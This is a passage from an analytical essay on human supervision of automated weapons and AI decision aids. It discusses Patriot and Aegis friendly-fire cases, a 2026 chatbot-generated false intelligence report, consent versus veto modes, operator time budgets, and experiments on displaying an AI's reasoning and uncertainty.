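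In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the US Army, argues that the Army had drilled crews in set procedures and left them poorly prepared to supervise a complicated automated system. When such a system works well for long periods, its operators have little to do, but they still need enough expertise to recognise the rare occasions when it is wrong.

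On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, explains that the Army had become more cautious after the loss of the Tornado. Crews now kept their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing. When an apparent missile appeared on screen, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The officer had not ordered the battery to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

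By this account, the standby setting let the crew veto a launch, and the order to get ready removed that veto. To stop the launch, the crew needed to know both whether the system's classification was right and what the system would do next. An operator who thought the launchers were waiting for a separate order to fire would have seen no reason to check the classification quickly.

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. For an operator deciding whether to fire, this rate is more relevant than the very low rate of two losses in 41,000 sorties, because it covers only objects that the system and its crew treated as targets. But with only 11 engagements it is very uncertain, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

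### A chatbot's answer in a standard report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials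 examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and stopped the operation.

The second use of AI made the first harder to notice. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, with some reason, because an analyst has normally weighed the sources and stands behind the conclusion. AI can produce the same format even when nobody has done that work. If the chatbot's answer had not been formatted as a standard report, a commander might have asked who had checked it.

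The commanders therefore could not calibrate their trust in the AI, because they did not know they were relying on one and had no reason to apply whatever they knew about the weaknesses of chatbots. To override the report, they needed to ask how the analyst had reached the conclusion, and then have someone read the manifest again. This may have seemed less necessary because the conclusion drew on both public and secret sources, which can make it look as if two sources had confirmed it. Their time pressure also differed from Captain Rogers's. The public accounts do not say how long the preparations lasted, but getting aircraft and a boarding team ready takes much longer than the minute the Patriot crew had.

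It is unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the chatbot hallucinated its conclusion, while other accounts say that it misidentified the material. The difference affects which check would work. Anyone who compares the report with the manifest can spot an invented item, because the manifest will not list it. But if the chatbot mistook an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear component, the part would be on the manifest, and only someone who knew what it was for would see the mistake.

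The late check found both the error and the AI's involvement, but we don't know why officials carried out that check. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's report leaves open how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light. If every boarding requires such a review, the checks worked, though late. If the review happened only because one official had doubts, the next false report might get through.

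Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted a wrong answer from software, better than the commanders, who thought they were reading a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, some intelligence officers failed to question their sources or explain their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

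The only evidence for the episode is four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, but they gave no details that outsiders could check. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the various AI systems said the government has no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

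### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Keating reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Gupta cites a Reuters report that American investigators believed US forces were responsible, and a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list. A preliminary Pentagon review found that an intelligence error about the location probably caused the strike. As of October 2026, the most likely explanation in public accounts was outdated data.

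US forces were using Maven at the time, but that does not show that Maven selected the school. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets that day with Maven's help, and that Palantir later changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change suggests that Palantir saw a weakness in the software, but it does not show that the weakness caused the accident.

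Maven may have shown a reviewer an old record as if it were current. Or staff may have copied the error from a list that people had drawn up long before, in which case the strike might have happened without any AI. There may also have been too many targets for anyone to have time to check the school's record, even if the software worked as intended. Deciding between these explanations would require investigators to publish what Maven displayed about the site, how old the underlying record was, and what the people who approved the strike looked at. Until then, there is not enough information to conclude that AI caused the deaths at Minab or to rule it out.

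### What so few cases can show

The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews both lacked what Lee and See call specificity, or trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. The *Vincennes* crew needed to rely on Aegis for the aircraft's altitude, which it measured well, but not for the aircraft's identity, which it could not determine. The Patriot crew could rely on its radar to show that something was approaching, but needed to doubt the computer's classification of it. A commander who studied only the *Vincennes* might tell crews to trust their systems more, which would make an accident like the Tornado's more likely. Studying only the Tornado might lead a commander to give the opposite instruction, which would make an accident like that of the *Vincennes* more likely. Neither instruction would have helped the commanders who read the report on the Chinese ship, because they needed to know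 that an AI had been involved.

Missing information made matters worse in all of these cases. The airliner did not answer its radio, the Tornado did not answer the friend-or-foe query, and the intelligence report did not mention the chatbot. The crews took the silence as support for what they already believed, although a friendly or civilian aircraft can also fail to answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such aircraft fail to answer, which a crew can find out before an operation but not during one.

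These cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen. They became known because people died or nearly did, and nobody has counted the times a crew acted the same way and was right. Officers on warships probably accept their colleagues' spoken reports every day without checking the readout, and most of those reports are correct. Readers of an inquiry also know the outcome, so the clue that mattered stands out far more to them than it did to the crew.

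A single case can still disprove a general claim. A trained crew may not use accurate data on its consoles, as happened on the *Vincennes*, and a crew with the authority to hold fire may fire anyway when the system mislabels the target, as in the Tornado shootdown. The evidence of how the *Vincennes* mistake happened is unusually good because investigators could compare the crew's memories with Aegis recordings. For the Chinese ship, the equivalent evidence would be the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, which nobody has published.

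## How are teams designed when there are only seconds to decide?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Operators never get all of the available time, because the software uses part of it to produce a recommendation and the unit needs part of it to carry out the order. Designers can compare the remaining time with the time a proper check takes, and choose what the system does if the operator doesn't answer in time.

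### A time budget for one minute

Suppose that a radar picks up an object, and that after 60 seconds nobody can change the outcome. The software needs 10 seconds to produce a recommendation, and carrying it out takes 15. The operator has to finish by the 45-second mark, which leaves a decision window of 35 seconds:

| Step | Seconds needed | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Software produces the recommendation | 10 | 10 |
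| Operator notices it | 5 | 15 |
| Operator reads it | 10 | 25 |
| Operator checks a second source | 15 | 40 |
| Operator accepts, changes or rejects it | 5 | 45 |
| Unit carries out the order | 15 | 60 |

The operator's four steps use the whole window. An operator who is talking on the radio and notices the recommendation ten seconds late has only five seconds left for a 15-second check. These figures are invented, but a unit can get real ones by timing its own crews.

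One recommendation a minute would keep the operator busy 58 per cent of the time. At two a minute, each 30 seconds would bring 35 seconds of work, or 117 per cent of the time available. An operator who checked everything would finish the second recommendation five seconds too late and the third ten seconds too late. Dropping the check reduces the work to 20 seconds per recommendation, or 67 per cent of the operator's time. Operators under pressure tend to drop it because it is the only step they can skip and still give an answer.

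Operators can still check some recommendations. But after a full check, they reach the next recommendation five seconds late and have no time to check it, so at this pace they can check at most every other one. They need a way to choose which to check, such as giving strikes priority over camera movements.

An average also doesn't show bursts. If two recommendations arrive together, the operator must notice both at once and check neither to answer them in 35 seconds, even if the next hour is quiet.

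A single DASH-2 tool produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 50 hours to review them. The tools also ranked their solutions by the commander's intent and the changing situation, DefenseScoop reported, so an operator could read only the top three for each of the 20 or so problems, which would take about half an hour. But the ranking would then determine what the operator sees. If a tool ignores cloud cover when it ranks, all three options might rely on an infrared weapon.

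### Consent mode and veto mode

In consent mode the system acts only if the operator approves, so opportunities are missed when the operator is slow. In veto mode it acts unless the operator stops it in time, so a slow operator lets mistakes through. Consent mode is older. In SAGE, the American air defence network of the late 1950s, computers turned radar reports into tracks and highlighted the defences within range, and operators ordered the engagement, according to CNAS (2021).

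Aegis and Patriot offer both modes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings:

| What the setting does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Software picks out threats, and a person orders the shot | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
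| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

Patriot has separate settings for identification and firing, as a 1987 US Army manual explains. A crew can therefore leave identification to the computer but keep the decision to fire. It then approves every shot, but relies on an identification that no crew member made. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

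The best evidence on how consent mode fails comes from aviation. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each containing a different hidden conflict. During the descents, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions about route and altitude). The automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilots could refuse.

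In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. The pilots in the study often missed both kinds, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did worst with implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

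Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how a 757's flight computer deletes the altitude limits already programmed for the descent when the pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots tend to check only that the changes they asked for have happened, so they don't look for the deletion. An operator could make the same mistake by approving a drone strike without noticing that the software has also moved a second drone to cover an empty road, leaving a supply convoy unwatched.

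More time would not have solved the whole problem. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice one kind of faulty behaviour. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

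Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first effect makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is more surprising, since we might expect suspicious pilots to check more, and it is a reason to doubt that telling operators to distrust their software will help them catch its mistakes.

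Olson and Sarter tested pilots only in consent mode, so their results can't tell us whether veto mode would have been better or worse.

### Comparing the defaults

A simple calculation shows when each mode is better. Suppose that the software is right 90 per cent of the time and that the operator fails to respond to 20 per cent of its recommendations. Of every 100 recommendations, 18 right ones and 2 wrong ones then go unanswered:

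| Unanswered recommendations | Consent mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| **18 right** | 18 missed good actions | Carried out |
| **2 wrong** | Not carried out | 2 unchecked errors |

If the operator handles the other 80 equally well in both modes, veto mode is better only if 18 missed actions do more harm than 2 unchecked errors. That is the case when one unchecked error does less than nine times as much harm as one missed action.

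The operator's failure rate does not affect this threshold, although a higher rate increases the harm from choosing the wrong default. If the operator failed to respond to half of the recommendations, consent mode would miss 45 good actions and veto mode would carry out 5 errors, and the ratio would still be nine.

The threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong. This is the earlier rule for when to override in another form, because veto mode in effect accepts every recommendation that nobody has examined. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, consent mode is the better choice only when an unchecked error is more than 99 times as harmful as a missed action.

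The calculation assumes that the software is as reliable on unanswered recommendations as on the rest. But operators often fail to respond because a lot is happening, and the software may also make more mistakes in those conditions. If it were right on only 70 per cent of the unanswered recommendations, consent mode would miss 14 good actions and veto mode would carry out 6 errors. The threshold would fall from 9 to about 2.3.

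Operators may also pay less attention in veto mode, because the work gets done without them. If they fail to respond to 40 per cent of recommendations instead of 20, and judge correctly whenever they do respond, veto mode carries out 4 errors, while consent mode misses 18 actions. The threshold then falls to 4.5.

In consent mode, busy operators may approve recommendations without reading them. If they approved the 20 they had no time to read, the system would carry out 18 right actions and 2 wrong ones, as in veto mode, and the log would record all 20 as approved by a person. Hawley concludes from his years of work on Patriot that automation supervised by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

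### Why Patriot's default changed

A default that suits one situation can be wrong for another, as Patriot's history shows. According to Hawley, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Missing a warhead would have been disastrous, and there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly, so an unchecked error is far more dangerous.

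When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in 1991, and the Army left that war with great confidence in it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Hawley, who had about 25 years' experience with the system, wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode.

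There are still good reasons for automatic modes. The Navy built Aegis because it had to defend a group of ships against many anti-ship missiles arriving at almost the same time, according to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. If ten missiles each required the 35 seconds of work in the time budget, one operator would need almost six minutes. Hawley accepts that people can't take part directly in every step of intercepting a ballistic missile, and warns that operators who supervise the automation too closely during a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

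One solution is to use veto mode for ballistic missiles, where the system fires unless the crew stops it, and consent mode for aircraft, where it fires only if the crew approves. The computer's classification of the target then also determines how much control the crew has. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the system can fire without the crew's approval in exactly the case where that approval is needed. The Patriot batteries involved in the loss of the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

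### Rules that the commander sets beforehand

A commander can make some decisions before the shift starts, when there is time to think and ask a lawyer. An Aegis crew does this with doctrines, which are stored rules for how the system handles tracks that meet set conditions. One doctrine sends a friend-or-foe query to every aircraft in a chosen area. Another removes tracks that match the pattern of weather clutter.

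Such rules can save a lot of time. If the software automatically held fire whenever an independent sensor contradicted a label, the operator would no longer need the 15-second check for that purpose. At two recommendations a minute, the work would take up 67 per cent of the operator's time instead of 117 per cent.

A slow operator does little immediate harm under this design, because the software applies the rules on its own. The design becomes dangerous when the situation changes and nobody updates the rule. Suppose the commander has told the software to keep the drone over the road until 15:00, by which time the patrol should have crossed. If the patrol is 20 minutes late and a distracted operator forgets to extend the rule, the software will list the drone as free while the patrol is still on the road.

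The Pentagon directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* limits this danger for engagements. Systems must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end it or get further input from the operator. A permission to fire should therefore expire by itself, but a rule that protects someone should probably stay in force until a person cancels it, as the late patrol shows.

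### Plays that the operator calls

A play is a plan that staff agree on and rehearse in advance. The operator starts it with one command, much as a quarterback calls a play in American football. A play called "cover patrol" might send the nearest drone to the road, put an artillery battery on call and open a radio channel to the patrol's leader. These steps would take 105 seconds of the operator's time as three separate recommendations, but the play requires only one decision about a plan the operator already knows.

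But the operator has to think to call the play. In consent mode, a recommendation on the screen at least reminds the operator that a decision is due, and the log records any recommendation that goes unanswered. If a distracted operator forgets to call a play, nothing happens, and there may be no record of the omission.

An operator can also give a familiar command that has an unexpected effect in the current mode. Olson describes how the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 tried to program a 3.0-degree descent. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. A play such as "cover patrol" carries a similar risk if it meant a surveillance drone last month and means an armed one today.

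### Automation that changes with workload

Another design gives the software more to do when the operator is busy and less when they are not. If each recommendation takes 35 seconds of work, an operator is fully occupied at about 1.7 recommendations a minute. A unit could set the threshold at 1.5 a minute. Above that rate, the system would move cameras unless the operator vetoed the move, but would still need the operator's consent for strikes. Either the operator or the software could make the switch.

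This would address a weakness of cockpit automation that researchers call "clumsy automation". Olson reports that the automation tends to reduce pilots' work during the cruise, when they have little to do, and add to it during departure and arrival, when they are already busy reprogramming routes and altitudes.

But an operator may be silent for reasons other than overload. Suppose the software switches to veto mode after three unanswered recommendations. If an operator spends a minute asking the legal adviser whether a strike is lawful, the system will treat the operator as overloaded and start acting alone just when the operator is being careful. The operator may then return to the screen believing nothing has happened without their approval. The Patriot officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 made a similar mistake about what the system would do next.

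Richard and colleagues cite findings that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when it fails. They also report that the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often stronger than experience. A system that takes control during the busiest minutes is therefore hard for the operator to correct. A unit could instead give the operator fewer recommendations, by holding back the less urgent ones or sending some to a colleague, and leave the operator's authority over the rest unchanged.

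### Overriding part of a recommendation

Operators can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. In the drone example, the flight takes four minutes and the launcher will drive off in five, so the operator can delay for up to a minute, perhaps long enough to call the patrol's leader. They can change one assignment, giving the strike to the artillery battery and leaving the drone over the road. Or they can send the drone and recall it later. If they recall it after two minutes, it will take another two to return, leaving the road unwatched for four minutes in total.

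A designer can split the recommendation in two because the flight is reversible and the strike is not. The drone could leave at once, in veto mode, while the strike still required consent. The operator would then have more than four minutes, instead of one, to find out whether the truck is a launcher or a milk lorry. Moving a drone by mistake usually does little harm, so the flight easily meets the condition for veto mode, but a strike that could kill a lorry driver does not. Splitting the decision doesn't help if moving the drone causes the harm, for example if someone plants a bomb on the road while it is away.

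Patriot gives its operators few chances for this kind of partial control, and Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none". Operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not do so before the F/A-18 was hit. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. By his account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. The crew probably didn't know there was an aircraft to save, so the ability to abort would have been of little use to them.

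Changing part of a plan can also take longer than rejecting all of it. Olson cites a study of airline-style automated cockpits in which more than 75 per cent of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. If choosing another weapon takes 20 seconds instead of 5, the operator's work in the time budget rises from 35 seconds to 50. An operator who also checks a second source then has no time to choose another weapon, even if the option is in the menu.

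### Who may override whom

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that authorisation, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war, and no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

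A second approver adds time even when everyone agrees. If that person needs 5 seconds to notice the request, 10 to read it and 5 to answer, the total rises to 55 seconds when only 35 are available. A unit can avoid this delay by letting the second person stop an action without requiring their approval to start it, which adds time only if they intervene.

A second person may improve safety less than a commander expects. Olson reports that when procedures require a second pilot to confirm the first pilot's entries, the second catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation in much the same way. Someone who watches a different source, such as the patrol's radio channel, is more likely to notice what the operator has missed.

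Designers also have to decide whether the machine can override the person. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally selected a mode in which the autopilot climbs away from the ground. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing, but the autopilot of that time did not disengage in response. They could have disconnected it, but they didn't work out that it was causing the problem. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Olson uses the accident to illustrate what happens when operators remain responsible for a system but lack the authority, or the understanding, to stop it.

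### Does approval within seconds count as control?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Army Technology that he "would not call it meaningful human control" if a weapon chooses the target and the person can only veto its choice. Hawley similarly complains that nobody has clearly defined the American requirement for "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, and that officials say they meet it even when it means little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

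Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, on the grounds that an operator with less time may approve recommendations without scrutiny. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. The minimum would rule out designs that allow even less time, but in the time budget above, five seconds is only long enough to notice a recommendation. A system could therefore comply and still leave the operator no time to read the recommendation, let alone check it.

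A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) argues that Pentagon policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, rather than concentrating, as it does now, on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. On this view, a commander who chooses the area, the hours and the permitted targets may exercise more control than an operator who presses a button 35 seconds after an alert. The approach suits missile defence, where nobody can deliberate over each shot. But a commander who sets limits in the morning can't know that a patrol will ask for cover in the afternoon, and someone on shift may be the only person who knows about the request.

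Richard and colleagues argue that when operators approve almost every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision, and they advise units to record when and why operators reject recommendations. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that operators have given up the decision, because the software may simply be right most of the time.

The time available limits which mistakes an operator can catch. In 35 seconds, an operator can check whether another sensor's data supports a label or whether a patrol has asked for the drone, but not whether a building that has been on a target list for years is now a school. Operator approval can't guard against that last kind of mistake, so someone has to catch it before the recommendation reaches the screen.

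## What must an operator know about why the AI wants to move assets or change priorities?

An operator who has 35 seconds to judge a recommendation can check only one or two facts about it, so they need to know which facts could change the answer. Suppose that a surveillance drone is watching sector A and the software recommends moving it to sector B. The software multiplies the chance of a useful sighting in the next hour by the points the commander has assigned to such a sighting. It then subtracts a cost for the time the drone spends flying between sectors:

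| Option | Chance of a sighting | Points for a sighting | Cost of the flight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay in A** | 0.30 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Move to B** | 0.50 | 8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The move gains half a point. But if the commander raises the value of a sighting in A to 12 points, perhaps because a convoy is about to pass through, staying scores 3.6 and the move loses 0.1 points. The chances haven't changed, and the arithmetic is right both times. An operator who sees only "move drone to B" can't tell that the advice depends on a value the commander may have changed since the software last received it.

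### What the operator has to check

The operator needs to know the software's aim and the weights it uses. Here the aim is to get useful sightings within an hour. If the commander put the drone over A to warn the convoy of an ambush, an empty road is good news for the convoy and doesn't justify moving the drone.

The operator also needs to know that the move means losing a 30 per cent chance of seeing something useful in A. The net gain of 0.5 does not show this loss, or that the unit in A bears it while the unit in B gets the benefit.

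The age of the data can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the 0.50 for sector B comes from a two-hour-old report of vehicles there. If there is a one-in-five chance that the vehicles have left, in which case the drone would find nothing, the chance of a sighting falls to 0.40. The move then scores 2.7, and the drone should stay.

The software can list the constraints it has applied, such as fuel, airspace and weather, but not one that nobody entered, such as a patrol's radio request for cover. However, the display can show when each source last sent data. If it is 14:00 and the last patrol request arrived at 09:10, the operator has reason to ask whether the feed has failed.

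Finally, the operator needs to know what would reverse the advice. Setting the two scores equal gives the tipping point for each input. For the value of a sighting in A (*V*), 0.30 × *V* = 3.5, so the tipping point is about 11.7.

| Input | Value used | Staying in A is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a sighting in A | 10 | above 11.7 |
| Chance of a sighting in A | 0.30 | above 0.35 |
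| Points for a sighting in B | 8 | below 7 |
| Chance of a sighting in B | 0.50 | below 0.44 |
| Cost of the flight | 0.5 | above 1.0 |

These figures assume that only one input is wrong. If the chance in A is really 0.33 and the chance in B is 0.47, neither error alone would reverse the advice, but together they do, because staying then scores 3.30 and moving scores 3.26. A display that shows a comfortable margin on every input can therefore make the advice look safer than it is.

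### Why B and not C?

Suppose the drone could also go to a nearer sector, C, where a sighting is worth 9 points and has a 0.40 chance, and the flight subtracts 0.2 points. C scores 3.4, only 0.1 less than B. An explanation that compares B only with staying in A omits C, so the choice looks clearer than it is. A drop in the chance of a sighting in B from 0.50 to just under 0.49 would be enough to make C the better choice.

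A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between two options. Compared with C, B gains 0.4 more points for sightings but loses 0.3 more for the journey there, so it leads by 0.1. If the drone's camera could also see the patrol's road from C, the operator might reasonably give up that 0.1 for a benefit the calculation left out. An operator who knew only that B had the highest score would not know how small its lead was.

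The best comparison depends on what the operator already thinks. The National Academies committee notes that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener believes. An operator who expects the drone to stay in A needs to hear why B is better than A, while one who was about to send it to C needs to hear why B is better than C. Software usually can't tell which alternative the operator has in mind, but it can let the operator pick one and then show how it differs from the recommendation.

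### Whose priorities?

An operator may object to a recommendation that is right for the force as a whole. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because its goals can seem to conflict with theirs when it acts on a wider range of information than they can see. For example, an operator at a headquarters in sector A might see a drone leave just before a convoy arrives, without knowing that the software is following a division commander's order to put sector B first.

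Chiou and Lee propose in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that a system should put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the local goals of the person using it. Where appropriate, it could also show how certain it is that its advice serves those shared goals. This is one of five criteria they are still developing and have not yet tested on people. For the drone, a simpler step would be to show who set sector A's value of 10 points, and when. If the display reads "division commander, 06:00", an operator who knows about the convoy has a reason to call the commander.

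Chiou and Lee argue that more information alone won't be enough for people to work well with AI in the long run. The National Academies committee similarly wants operators to be able to influence a system as well as understand it. In this case, the operator could raise the 10 to a 12 and see the ranking change. But an operator who can edit the weights can also keep a drone by inflating the value of their own sector, so the unit has to decide who may edit the weights.

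### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues, whose work for the US Army includes several of the experiments below, proposed the most widely tested scheme for deciding what to display in 2014. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model takes its three levels from an account of how people understand a situation, in which a person perceives what is there, grasps what it means and predicts what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out what the software should show at each level:

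| Level | What the software shows | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Aims and actions** | Its current state, goals and plans | Move to B to look for vehicles |
| **2. Reasons** | Its reasoning and the constraints it applied | Vehicles reported in B; enough fuel; airspace clear |
| **3. Predictions** | Likely results, chance of success and uncertainty | 50 per cent chance of a sighting; A unwatched for an hour |

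Uncertainty belongs to the third level and can change how the operator sees the other two. If the chance of a sighting in B could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, the move could score from 2.3 to 4.7. Staying in A scores 3.0, so the advice to move might be wrong even if every other number is right.

In the account of human understanding, each level builds on the one below, but the model's levels are independent, so a display can show predictions without reasons. The 2018 article shows why reasons matter with an example in which the software plans around three constraints and the operator tells it to ignore one, based on an intelligence report the software lacks. Without the list of constraints, the operator might never notice that one no longer mattered.

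The model is a guide to kinds of information, so a display could follow it and still omit sector C, the missing patrol request and the 11.7-point threshold. The 2018 article extends the model so that the person also gives the software information, including their own goals and reasons. The operator could then tell the software about the convoy.

### Experiments with several uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested the levels on college students who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each student completed eight missions in which the software showed only aims and plans, eight in which it also showed reasons, and eight in which it showed reasons and predictions, including uncertainty.

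The first-choice plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software's calculation left out something, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. The same problem arises in the drone example when the commander raises the value of A to 12. A participant who always took the first plan would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

People performed best with all three levels. They were better at accepting the plan when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, and they trusted the software more. The extra information did not increase their response time or workload. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which transparency had benefits but also slowed people down and increased their workload. In one such experiment, by Helldin and colleagues (2014), people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain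 the sensors were, but they took longer and worked harder.

Mercado and colleagues showed predictions and uncertainty together, so they couldn't tell which had helped. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated the two in a similar base-defence task. One display showed aims and reasons, another added predictions, and a third also added uncertainty. According to the 2018 article, people again did best with the most information and reported no more workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. The designers had also moved the explanations from the map to a separate area below it, with text and sliding bars, so the delay may have come from the new layout, the extra content or both.

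In a third experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017), people watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasons better and predicted its next state better when the display included predictions as well as reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. But this experiment measured understanding and trust, not whether people caught bad recommendations.

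Findings conflict on whether showing uncertainty helps. Stowers and colleagues' participants performed best when they could see the uncertainty information, but *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, reports that this information may make software seem less usable and less trustworthy. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), also based on two studies, trust rose as the displays showed more but stopped rising when they added uncertainty. These papers come from the same line of research and may describe some of the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. A loss of trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because an operator who learns that the chance of a sighting in B could be as low as 0.35 ought to trust the recommendation less.

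### How much reasoning to show

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that giving people a short reason helped them catch mistakes, but adding one more detail undid much of the benefit. Of the 76 people they recruited, mostly through a university in Florida, 60 completed the first experiment. Each participant guided a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from headquarters.

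Over three missions, software called RoboLeader recommended 18 changes of route, of which 12 were right and 6 wrong. The map showed possible hazards on the current route, and headquarters sent messages confirming whether each one was real or had cleared. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as "dense fog ahead". The third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as "1 hour".

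| Average per person | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted (of 12)** | 11.15 | 10.90 | 11.25 |
| **Wrong advice rejected (of 6)** | 2.75 | 4.86 | 3.35 |
| **Decision time (seconds)** | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| **Trust score (12 to 84)** | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw only the recommendation accepted 54 per cent of the wrong advice, while those who also saw the reason accepted 19 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected right advice or in how long they took. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.4 without a reason and 2.2 with one. Seeing the reason did not increase reported workload.

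Seeing the AI's reason probably helped people because they knew which message from headquarters to look for. Someone who reads "dense fog ahead" can check whether headquarters has said the fog has cleared, while someone who reads only "change route" has to remember every recent message and work out which one matters.

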